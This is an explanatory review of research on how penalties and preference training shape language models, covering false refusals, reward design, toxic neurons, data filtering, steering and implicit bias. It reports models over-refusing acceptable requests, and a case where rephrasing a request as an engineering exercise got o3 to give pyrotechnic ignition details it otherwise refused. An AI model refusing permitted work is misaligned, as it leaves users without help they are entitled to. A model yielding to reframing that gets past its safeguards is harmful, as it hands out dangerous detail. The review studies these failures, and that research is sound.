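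In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested finished chat models instead. They asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man. When the user wrote the instruction in AAE without stating an identity, refusals dropped almost to zero. These answers were also closer to the original Wikipedia text, but more negative in tone.

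Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training makes models react to explicit identity words more than to dialect. This is plausible, but the African American English version was a single artificial instruction that began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the result may not hold for real speakers. Both models had also gone through all of post-training, so the study can't show whether penalties caused the refusals.

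### Why refusing pays

A scorer that checks only for harm is unlikely to penalise "I can't help with that", because the sentence contains no insult, false claim or dangerous instruction. A model can also give this reply to any prompt. Refusing is therefore an easy way for a model in training to avoid penalties, and it can learn to refuse acceptable requests too, which is called false refusal.

A simple calculation shows how the size of the penalty matters. Suppose an acceptable answer earns +1, a harmful one −R and a refusal 0. If the scorer would judge the model's answer harmful with probability p, answering earns (1 − p) − pR on average. This beats refusing only if

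p < 1 / (1 + R)

With a penalty of R = 1, the model should answer only if the risk is below 50%. The threshold falls to 10% at R = 9 and 1% at R = 99. A developer who raises the penalty to 99 to eliminate the last harmful answers therefore also trains the model to refuse requests that it has a 98% chance of answering acceptably.

Flaws in the reward model can also contribute. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists overcautious responses among the typical results of optimising too far against a learned reward.

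Researchers measure false refusals with acceptable requests that look harmful. Röttger and colleagues published a collection of such requests, XSTest, in 2023, and in 2024 An and colleagues described a way to generate them automatically. Researchers usually measure the share of these requests that a model refuses. They also need to consider the share of harmful requests that it fulfils, because a model that answers everything has no false refusals.

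### Grading the answer instead of rewarding refusal

OpenAI responded to the problem by changing what the reward measures. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal training is brittle because it teaches a model to judge the request rather than its own answer. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It gave them in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a request for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen".

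Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, gives every answer two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that follows the content rules, 0 for a severe violation and in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it explains why it can't and offers useful alternatives. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

The invented scores in the next table show how this rule might treat four replies to the pyrotechnics request, with the average reward of 0.3 as the baseline.

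| Reply | h | s | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the technical details | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Some of the details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| General safety advice and where to find specifications | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

No reply has a negative reward, but two have negative advantages, including the bare refusal. If training had simply rewarded refusals, the bare refusal would have become more likely. But the rule can also reinforce minor violations. In this batch, a reply with some of the forbidden details gains probability because its reward is above average.

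To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the answers. The new version was safer than the refusal-trained version on dual-use prompts, which have both harmless and harmful purposes, and about as safe on the rest. Human reviewers also compared the two on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% of the other's, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of answers they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for the new version.

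GPT-5 improved even more over o3, with safety gains of 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On questions about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison between the two matched versions is better evidence for the method.

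Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the new version had also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning. These examples showed it when to answer fully, when to give only general guidance and when to refuse with an explanation. Yuan and colleagues don't separate the effect of the examples from that of the product rule. They also report a small loss of safety on malicious requests about illegal activity, though they think the additional failures were probably minor.

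The gains in helpfulness are less relevant to false refusals than they look. The largest, more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, came on malicious prompts, where a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2 or more. Much of that gain therefore comes from better refusals. On harmless prompts, where every refusal is a false one, the gain was small. The biology prompts included harmless questions meant to detect false refusals, but Yuan and colleagues report only average scores for the whole set, not a false-refusal rate. A later method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), deliberately leaves unchanged which prompts a model refuses and tries only to make the refusals more constructive. It would therefore not reduce the number of false refusals, though it would make them less frustrating.

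The product rule also relies on an accurate safety score, s. If the scorer sets s to 0 for a harmless answer because of its dialect or an identity word, the reward is 0 however helpful the answer is. Yuan and colleagues report results by the user's intent and by type of harm, but not by dialect or social group, so it is unclear whether the new training avoids the bias found in earlier classifiers.

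## Does the model lose the ability to produce what was penalised?

Judging by the models whose internals researchers have examined, a model usually keeps the ability to produce what was penalised. The penalty makes the output less likely, but most of what the model needs to produce it stays in the weights. Under some conditions, a penalised example can teach a model something it didn't know, though so far only a highly artificial experiment has shown this.

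### Low probability and missing knowledge

A model that never produces insults may be unable to produce them, or it may be able to but not do so. Sampling its output can't show which is true.

In theory, training with a KL term should preserve the model's ability to produce penalised outputs. The optimal policy produces equally penalised outputs less often but keeps the ratios between them the same as in the starting model. If 70% of the starting model's overt insults were name-calling and 30% were swearing, and all were penalised equally, the few that remain would be divided in the same way. A model that had lost the ability to write insults could not reproduce this split, so it would fall short of the optimum.

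A model that lost its knowledge of insults could still come close to maximising the objective. If a policy produces insults with probability q, and its distribution over those insults has a KL divergence of D from the starting model's, the objective falls by β × q × D. With β = 0.5, q = 0.002 and D = 1, that is 0.001. The objective therefore barely penalises losing the knowledge, and it doesn't reward erasing it. Whether the model keeps the knowledge depends on how training changes the network, which only experiments can show.

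### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the source of toxic text inside GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters and 24 layers. The vector x that represents the text so far has 1,024 numbers, and each layer in turn adds something to it. Part of each layer is a block of 4,096 neurons, and each neuron adds

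f(k · x) × v

to the vector. Here k and v are the neuron's two learned vectors, called the key and the value, and f is a function that is close to zero for negative inputs and grows for positive ones. The key determines when the neuron is active, and the value determines which tokens it makes more likely.

To find the neurons that promote toxic language, the team first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's final vectors whether a text is toxic. They used 561,808 labelled comments, and the probe was right 94% of the time. A linear probe is itself a direction in the model's vector space, so the team picked out the 128 neurons whose value vectors pointed closest to that direction. Several of these neurons promoted swear words, and one promoted words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting a single neuron's value vector from the final vector lowered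 the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 provocative prompts. This is good evidence that the directions influence the output and don't merely correlate with it.

Lee and colleagues then trained the model by DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one they had steered towards toxicity. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. Every part of the network, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means an identical direction.

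The toxic neurons had become less active because the vector x reaching them had changed. DPO had made tiny adjustments to many neurons in earlier layers, most of them inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron still has a slightly negative activation, so shifting its value vector in one direction moves x a little in the opposite direction. In an invented example, a toxic neuron with key k is active because k · x is 0.5, and 2,000 earlier neurons each have an activation of −0.05. If DPO shifts each of their value vectors by −0.01 along some direction, each contributes +0.0005, and together they move x by 1 in that direction. If k has an inner product of −0.6 with the direction, k · x drops to −0.1 and the toxic neuron becomes inactive.

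The model could have lost the ability to write toxic text even though training changed its weights only slightly, since those changes were enough to suppress such text. Lee and colleagues therefore made a small edit to the trained model, which returned its toxicity to the original level without making the model less fluent. The edit contained no examples of toxic text, so the information needed to write it must still have been in the model.

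### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models and found that the toxic neurons account for only a small part of the reduction in toxicity. Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, is a co-author.

In each pre-DPO model, the team set the activations of selected neurons to their post-DPO averages. If those neurons were responsible for the improvement, this change alone should reproduce it. The table shows average toxicity on the same provocative prompts, scored by a different classifier. The "toxic neurons" are the 256 whose value vectors lie closest to the probe's direction.

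| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |

Most of the reduction came from small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, 52% to 58% of all neurons pushed less towards toxicity than before, while the rest pushed slightly more. Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that pushed less into four groups, according to whether a neuron's value points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Changing all four groups at once roughly matched or exceeded DPO's effect. This result is only modestly informative, because the four groups together contain every neuron that shifted away from toxicity, which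 is more than half the network, and so were likely to reproduce the effect.

The two studies disagree about the mechanism but agree that the ability survives. The neurons' values kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 in all four models, and Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO leaves harmful capabilities "merely thinly masked". For the three larger models this is an inference, because the team didn't try to bring the toxicity back. They cite Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that further fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the people doing it mean no harm. Harmless examples are unlikely to teach a model to be harmful, so this also suggests that the ability was there all along. All four models were base models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they received only one narrow round of DPO. A modern chatbot goes through far more post-training, which may change its weights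 more.

Both teams suspect that the KL term keeps the changes small and widely spread. If they are right, the term that preserves a model's fluency also preserves its ability to write toxic text. Neither team tested this by training with different values of β.

### Learning from a penalised example

Toxic language is in the pretraining data, so a model has learned it before the first penalty. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, asked whether a model can learn something it has seen only in penalised examples.

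A model may keep the ability to produce a string it was penalised for. To make that string unlikely while leaving similar strings alone, the model has to tell it apart from them. If the string is random, the model can only do this by storing much of it. The penalty determines how the model uses the stored string in training, but another part of the network might come to use it differently.

Roger's strings were passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from a set of 26, and the model was Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters. Training had three phases:

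1. The model learned to produce random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO trained it to prefer random passwords to a fixed list of 2,560 others, which it saw 60 times each. To keep these penalties low, the model had to memorise the list. Roger froze the second half of the network during this phase.
3. The model learned to produce 95% of the listed passwords after the word "reverse", while DPO continued to penalise the whole list after "regular".

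The model was never trained to produce the remaining 5% of the passwords on the list. Even so, at the best point in the third phase, it gave their tokens a probability 13% above chance after "reverse", on average over eight runs. It had evidently learned a general rule, roughly "after this word, produce what you would otherwise avoid", and applied it to these passwords too.

Roger's abstract describes this as guessing passwords 13% more often than random guessing would, but the 13% is per token. Chance is 1 in 26, or 3.8%, and the model reached about 4.3%. Over 16 tokens, that makes a typical held-out password about seven times as likely as chance, but with more than 10²² possible passwords, the model would still almost never guess one. The effect is real, though. It was statistically significant, and random passwords the model had never seen stayed slightly below chance on the same measure,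 so picking the best moment to measure doesn't explain it.

The effect also occurred only under narrow conditions. It disappeared without the two prefixes or without the freezing, required the held-out passwords to make up less than a quarter of the list, and appeared in only some of the Pythia models. Most importantly, the third phase explicitly rewarded the model for producing other penalised strings. Ordinary safety training has no such direct reward, though Roger argues that a similar incentive could arise if penalised examples contain useful information, such as correct code that appears nowhere else.

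The result matters little for insults, since a model has seen plenty of them anyway, but it matters more for secrets. In *LLMs sometimes generate purely negatively reinforced text*, a post about the experiment, Roger advises developers to limit the sensitive information in training data, even if it always gets the lowest possible reward. The risk is probably greater when the penalised examples come from a fixed dataset, as they did in this experiment. In on-policy training, a model is penalised for a string only after producing it, and it would almost never produce a particular random password by accident.

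Wolf and colleagues (2023) proved, under certain assumptions, that behaviour which training reduces but doesn't remove can return in some contexts. Several research groups have therefore tried to change what the model knows, or the data it learns from.

### Filtering the data, or adding more toxic text

The most direct approach is to keep toxic text out of pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) note that large models are quite resistant to forgetting their training data, and more so as they get larger, which makes it appealing to act early. But they reject filtering out everything undesirable, arguing that it severely limits what a model can do. Welbl and colleagues' tests of strict filtering support this view.

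Filtering the training data also leaves more toxicity in a model's output than one might expect. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-1B, a model of about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, the filtered web text that Welbl and colleagues also used. On a scale from 0 to 100, its continuations still had an average toxicity score of 31 on RealToxicityPrompts and 41 on ToxiGen, a set of benign and toxic statements about 13 demographic groups. C4's filtering is imperfect, as all current filtering is, so these scores don't show what a perfect filter would achieve.

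Li and colleagues then did the opposite of filtering. They kept the clean text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, until these made up as much as 25% of the data. As expected, the base models became more toxic. With 10% of the data from 4chan, the scores rose to 46 on RealToxicityPrompts and 50 on ToxiGen. After post-training, the order reversed:

| Share of 4chan text | ToxiGen, after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts, after DPO |
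|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 16.0 |

DPO barely reduced toxicity in the model trained on clean data but cut it sharply in the others, most of all in those trained on 10% to 15% toxic data. This difference arose during DPO, since the earlier fine-tuning on example answers had left all the models within about two points of one another on ToxiGen.

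Their explanation starts from the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure a concept's entanglement as

max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the concept's direction, vⱼ runs over the directions of all other concepts, and all directions have length 1. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only 4 dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and the gap closed as its share of the data grew. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little of it can't suppress it without disturbing unrelated concepts, whereas a model that has seen more has a cleaner direction to push against. Probes for toxicity were indeed more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, but only by about one percentage point on average.

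This result is evidence against treating knowledge of toxic language as simply a danger to remove, since a model may need some of that knowledge to avoid toxic output. But Li and colleagues go too far in claiming to have definitively answered whether developers should filter toxic data. They tested one small model with two runs per mixture, and the DPO data consisted of general preferences, not examples of toxicity. Their result is also compatible with the experiments by Coalson and colleagues, where filtering worked, because those filtered models had no post-training. It is still unknown whether the advantage holds for large models, whose pretraining data contain far more toxic text even after filtering.

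### Rewriting and labelling

Rewriting toxic text is a compromise between keeping it and deleting it. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a collection of hate speech while keeping as much of the meaning as possible. A small model trained on the original hate speech identified which tokens to suppress during rewriting. The system produced several versions of each text and kept the one that best combined low toxicity with similarity to the original.

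After fine-tuning on the rewritten text, GPT2-XL gave at least one toxic continuation in 25 samples for 18% of prompts, down from 54%. For Llama-2-7B, the share fell from 59% to 16%. But Llama's perplexity more than doubled, from 7.5 to 18.4, and its output contained only about half as many distinct word pairs.

Shao and colleagues present rewriting as a way to stop a model from learning toxic language in the first place, but their experiment can't show this because all the models they used had already been pretrained on unfiltered or partly filtered web text. Fine-tuning them on clean text is another form of post-training, and it may hide the old knowledge just as DPO does. Testing the claim would require pretraining a model from scratch on rewritten data.

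Labelling keeps toxic text in the pretraining data but gives each passage a tag or score for how acceptable it is. When the model is used, the developer asks for text with a good label. Korbak, Shi and colleagues argue for using preferences during pretraining rather than leaving them to a later stage. Labelling does not try to remove knowledge. Roger points out that it trains the model to make unwanted text more likely after a bad label, and that some of this text may also appear after a good label if the model doesn't distinguish between the labels well enough.

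Li and colleagues compared their approach with two labelling methods by Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023). One attaches a numerical toxicity score to the text, and the other adds a sentence describing it as toxic or non-toxic. On ToxiGen, the two methods roughly halved the clean model's toxicity, from 41 to 22 and 19. On RealToxicityPrompts, they reduced it only from 31 to 28 and 30. The experiment doesn't show why the results differ, but labels may work well for the kinds of toxicity the labeller detects and poorly when a prompt strongly favours text that conflicts with the label.

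### Changing activations

If a model represents toxicity as a direction, a developer can also leave the weights alone and alter the vectors while the model generates text. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, collected toxic continuations from a model and identified the tokens whose removal made them less toxic. For each such token, they calculated which change to the model's final vector h would make it more likely. The main directions among these changes span a small "toxic subspace". At every step of generation, the method then replaces h with

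h − βPh

where Ph is the part of h that lies in the subspace. The β here is the strength of the intervention, not the weight of the KL term. At 0.5, the setting for Mistral-7B, it halves the toxic part of the vector and leaves everything else unchanged.

This lowered Mistral-7B's average toxicity from 50% to 31% and raised its perplexity from 7.7 to 9.2, while its accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and general knowledge stayed the same. On GPT-2 medium, it lowered toxicity only from 54.3% to 53.9%. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's limited capacity, but Yang and colleagues cut the same model's toxicity by more than half with a different edit. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by about 1% each, lowering those that promote toxicity and raising those that oppose it. This matched or slightly outperformed DPO on all four of their models, though the models'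 continuations of Wikipedia sentences became somewhat less accurate. The failure on GPT-2 medium therefore probably comes from the first method, perhaps because it acts only on the last layer.

Steering also worked better on the models trained partly on 4chan text. Li and colleagues steered the models by shifting the output of 30 attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in a text. With a weak shift, the toxicity score on ToxiGen was 36 for the clean model and 16 for the model with 10% 4chan text, and predictive accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both. A strong shift lowered the 4chan model's score to 3 but nearly doubled perplexity. When the team attacked both models with 200 automatically optimised prompts, about 80% of the attacks succeeded on each model without steering. Strong steering reduced this to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for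 the 4chan model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

None of these edits removes the toxic directions from the weights, so the protection lasts only as long as whoever runs the model applies the edit. This may be acceptable for a company that serves a model from its own computers, but it offers little protection once the weights are public.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, claim to go further and permanently unlearn toxic representations by fine-tuning. Their method estimates how necessary and sufficient each attention head is for toxic output and selects the highest-scoring heads. They report a toxicity reduction up to 5.34% greater than that of earlier methods. But the fine-tuning trains the selected heads to become better indicators of toxicity, so that later steering can act on them more precisely. "Unlearning" is a misleading name for this because it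 concentrates the model's knowledge of toxicity in those heads, although that might make the knowledge easier to delete.

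## Do penalties on biased statements remove bias?

Penalties can train a model to reject stereotypes when asked about them directly, but they do much less to stop stereotypes from affecting its other answers. In the most direct test, preference training almost eliminated open bias but left bias in associations roughly unchanged. Some biases also exist only as a pattern across many answers, which a penalty on single answers can't target.

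### Ninety doctors out of a hundred

Suppose a model writes 100 short stories about an unnamed doctor and calls the doctor "he" in 90 of them. No single story deserves a penalty, just as no single mechanic sentence in Winogender does.

A developer could penalise "he" anyway. By the formula for the best policy, a reward of −2 with β = 0.5 would cut the share of male doctors from 90% to 14%, which biases the output towards women instead. A penalty of β × log 9, or about 1.1, would give an even split. But the same penalty would skew other professions badly, as these invented figures show.

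| Profession | "He" before | "He" after a penalty of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 90% | 50% |
| Teacher | 40% | 7% |
| Nurse | 10% | 1% |

The right penalty depends on how often the model already writes "he" for each profession, and nobody can tell that from a single story.

If all 100 stories are scored together and each gets the same bad score, all the advantages are zero and training does not change the model. To avoid this, the algorithm has to compare one batch with another, or give the stories in a batch different scores.

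### Setting a target for the whole distribution

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), Khalifa and colleagues instead set a target for the distribution of the model's outputs. The developer might require that half of the doctors in the generated text be women and that the text otherwise stay as close as possible to what the starting model would write.

Let φ(y) be 1 if the doctor in story y is a woman and 0 if not. Of all the distributions in which φ averages 0.5, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model μ is

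p(y) = μ(y) × e^(λφ(y)) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1, and λ is whatever number produces the required average. In the example, the odds of a female doctor have to rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 1, so e^λ is 9. Each story about a female doctor becomes five times as likely, and each story about a male doctor falls to five ninths of its former probability. Within each group, the stories keep their ratios to one another, so the model's style and plots needn't change.

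This is the formula for the best policy under a KL term, with a reward of βλ for each story about a woman. But here the developer chooses the result, and the algorithm calculates the reward from samples. A further round of training then moves the policy towards p.

The developer still has to choose the target carefully. If a model writes equally many stories about doctors and nurses, and 90% of the doctors are men and 90% of the nurses are women, then half of its characters are women. This would meet a target of one half for the overall share, so each profession needs its own target. Someone must also decide whether the target for doctors should be one half or the actual share of women among doctors, because that choice can't be derived mathematically.

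### A reward for equal treatment

In *REFINE-LM*, Qureshi, Es-Sebbani and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on several answers at once. Their questions give the model no basis for an answer, as in "John got off the flight to visit Mary. [blank] was a senator." They asked each question in four versions, pairing each order of the names with "was a senator" and "was never a senator". The table gives invented probabilities for the blank.

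| First-named person | Statement | John | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | was a senator | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mary | was a senator | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| John | was never a senator | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Mary | was never a senator | 0.2 | 0.4 |

For each name, the method subtracts the average probability in the two negative versions from the average in the two positive ones. John gets 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30, and Mary gets 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20. The bias score C is half the difference between these two results, which is 0.25, and the reward is −|C|. Averaging over both orders cancels any tendency to pick the first name, and subtracting the negative versions cancels a general preference for "John". The reward reaches its maximum of 0 when the model treats both names alike.

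The team left the language model unchanged and trained only a small extra layer, which adjusts the probabilities of the 8 or 10 most likely next words. On LLaMA 2 13B, average bias fell from 0.287 to 0.032 for gender and from 0.145 to 0.018 for nationality. Bias for ethnicity and religion also fell by more than four fifths. A penalty can therefore reduce a bias that cannot be seen in any single answer, if the scorer compares the right answers.

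The method works only for one-word answers and one type of bias at a time, and the test questions had the same form as those used in training. Part of the improvement may come from making the model less certain about everything. When asked who was an accountant, Robert or April, a smaller model called RoBERTa originally gave "He" a probability of 0.445 and "She" 0.237. With the extra layer, its top five answers, which included "Both", all had probabilities between 0.127 and 0.177.

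Qureshi and colleagues report no loss of accuracy on a reading test, but their figures show this only for the model's first choice. The share of questions with the right answer among the top five fell from 96% to 91% for LLaMA 2 13B, and from 94% to 76% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Since the original model is unchanged, removing the added layer brings the bias back.

### Explicit and implicit bias

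Most developers penalise statements that a labeller or reward model rates as offensive, rather than differences between answers. This targets explicit bias, meaning biased statements about a group in a model's output. A model can also have implicit bias, which shows in its associations and decisions.

Psychologists measure implicit bias with the Implicit Association Test, which records how quickly people sort words. Someone who sorts faster when "male" and "career" share a key than when "female" and "career" do may associate men with careers. Reaction times mean little for a language model, so researchers ask it to pair the words instead.

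In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024, later published in PNAS), Bai, Wang and colleagues found no bias in GPT-4 with three standard bias benchmarks, but did find it with their word-pairing tests. According to Haq and Saldías's summary of the results for several models, implicit bias was strongest for race, followed by gender, health and religion, and larger models tended to have more of it.

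A model's explicit and implicit biases can be strongest in different categories. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) found that age was GPT-4's weakest explicit bias and its strongest implicit one. In English, explicit bias was low and implicit bias was high. Both were low in Chinese and French.

Dialect offers a test closer to ordinary use. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, later published in *Nature*, gave models social media posts in African American English (AAE) and in standard American English. They adapted a method from the 1960s in which people hear the same message in two accents and then describe the speakers. A prompt for a language model might read: He says "[post]". He is ___. For each trait, such as "lazy" or "intelligent", the score is the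 average of

log [p(trait | AAE post) / p(trait | standard post)]

A score above 0 means that the model associates the trait more with African American English (AAE). The prompts used for this score never mention race. When other prompts named African Americans, the models described them fairly positively, but their judgements based on dialect were negative. Models trained on human feedback had the strongest dialect bias.

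Hofmann and colleagues compared finished models, which differ in size, data and much else, so that last finding does not establish that penalising open racism makes hidden racism worse. A better test compares a single model before and after training.

### "Black" and "white" in Llama 3

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Llama 3 70B in *Aligned but Blind*, using 9,232 prompts. In the explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, black goes with "revolver" and white with "wallet". In the implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself. An unbiased model would agree with none of the explicit statements and would link "black" to the negative word in half of the implicit pairings.

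The base model agreed with 49.6% of the explicit statements, and the post-trained model with 8.1%. But on the implicit prompts, the share of pairings that linked "black" to weapons, guilt or negative words rose from 64.1% in the base model to 91.4% in the post-trained model.

The team's explanation is that the post-trained model no longer treats the words as racial unless the context makes this clear, so its safety training has no effect. To check this in Llama 3 8B, they took the internal vectors for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and inserted them into a question about whether a word refers to race or colour. The table shows how much more the vectors raised the probability of "color" than of "race". A negative number means they raised the probability of "race" more.

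| Words in the original prompt | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same words, with colour specified | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names typical of Black and white Americans | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The base model hardly distinguished between the three cases. The post-trained model treated ambiguous words almost exactly like colours and names as clearly racial.

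If this explains the bias, making the model treat the words as racial should reduce it. Sun and colleagues first recorded the vectors for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the implicit prompts. The share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Inserting the vectors in early layers reduced bias the most, and inserting them after the 18th layer had little effect.

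They then fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question received an answer about race, which reduced the figure to 42.4%. Agreement with explicit stereotypes also dropped sharply. But when the fine-tuning changed all layers, the model failed to give a clear answer to 16.8% of questions on a separate bias test, up from 0.7%. Fine-tuning only the first 20 layers kept this to 3.7%.

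The two interventions are good evidence that how the model treats these words affects how it pairs them. The first is the cleaner test, but it left the figure far above 50%. The second did more than clarify a meaning. Some of its example answers discussed discrimination, which could have made the model's answers about race more cautious in general. The 8-billion-parameter model was also an awkward choice because, after post-training, it still agreed with 61.1% of explicit stereotypes. Its safety training therefore often had no effect even when the subject was clear.

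### Did post-training make the model more racist?

The rise from 64.1% to 91.4% is an increase in bias by Sun and colleagues' definition, which counts an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. But "black" and "white" are also ordinary colour words, and much of the increase may come from a change in how the model interprets them, not in what it associates with Black people. English associates black with mourning, guilt and danger for reasons that may have nothing to do with race, and most revolvers are dark. When the prompt specified that the words were colours, the post-trained model's figure was 93.6%, almost the same as without the specification.

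Names such as DeShawn and Jake are less ambiguous. With these, the post-trained model made the biased pairing in only 38.5% of cases, so it linked the negative words more often to the white names. If post-training had only hidden racial bias, the bias should have shown up with names.

Some of the fall in explicit bias may also mean only that the post-trained model understood the task better. Base models often handle questionnaires badly, and the base model's 49.6% is close to the 50% that random answers would produce if half of the options counted as agreement.

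Finally, the comparison covers everything Meta did between the two versions, including fine-tuning on example answers. It can't show what penalties contributed.

### Persistence or increase?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, came closer to isolating the effect of preference training. They trained base Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters by DPO on pairs of answers that Anthropic had collected to make models less harmful, and tested for bias every 100 steps. Explicit bias fell almost to zero, while implicit bias stayed within a stable range.

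Because the team used DPO, even this experiment doesn't test penalties alone. A model with a billion parameters may have trouble with the pairing task, which would also keep its score steady. But if suppressing explicit bias generally increased implicit bias, the increase should have shown up here.

Zhao and colleagues also tested six finished models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the implicit test, each model filled two blanks in a sentence from a shuffled list of ten words, five for each group. In the explicit test, it said whether it agreed with the stereotypical version of the sentence. The table shows the lowest and highest share of stereotypical answers among the six.

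| Stereotype | Implicit test | Explicit test |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupation | 0.73–1.00 | 0.00–0.55 |
| Gender and career or family | 0.48–0.94 | 0.00–0.38 |
| Disability | 0.49–0.91 | 0.00–0.17 |
| Age | 0.45–0.86 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Gender and science or arts | 0.43–0.79 | 0.00–0.14 |
| Race | 0.27–0.46 | 0.00–0.01 |

The gap between the columns exaggerates the implicit bias, because a neutral score on the implicit test is above 0. A model that picked two words at random would give the stereotypical answer 28% of the time, and one that always picked a word from each group but assigned them at random would do so 50% of the time. Against these baselines, the results for gender and occupation show a very strong bias, while those for race show no clear bias. The race test used names, so its result agrees with Sun and colleagues' result for names.

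The explicit test also has a weakness, because many of the stereotypical answers concern jobs that men or women do dominate, so a model's agreement may just reflect employment statistics. This could help explain why the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, scored only 0.03 for explicit bias as a base model but averaged 0.21 across the six stereotypes after post-training. By this measure, post-training does not always reduce even explicit bias.

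Implicit bias also rose with the size of the base models, reaching about 0.72 in the largest. Penalties can't have caused this rise, because these models had not had any preference training. Larger models probably learn the associations in their training data better.

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran the controlled comparison on dialect bias that Hofmann and colleagues' study lacked. They trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, using DPO, ORPO and RLOO. ORPO learns from pairs of answers, as DPO does, but doesn't use the starting model for comparison. RLOO is a form of REINFORCE that samples four answers and uses the average reward of the other three as each answer's baseline.

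Before training, the model linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits to AAE, and neutral ones to standard English. All three methods left this pattern largely intact, and some slightly amplified the bias. Longer training, other preference datasets and a different base model made little difference. When the posts in the two dialects differed in content, almost every version of the model associated less prestigious jobs with AAE. Training on about 75,000 preference examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into AAE shifted the associations only slightly.

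Bias towards groups named in the prompt was easier to change but didn't disappear. In every model, the five traits most strongly linked to African Americans were unfavourable on average. Barnhart and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights, so fuller training might have had more effect. Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3 had a flatter pattern but linked nearly all traits more strongly to standard English, which the team considers a new bias.

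The commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) suggests that training on human preferences may itself spread bias, because the people who supply the preferences have implicit biases too. This is possible, but the experiments so far mostly show that implicit bias persists through preference training, not that the training generally increases it.

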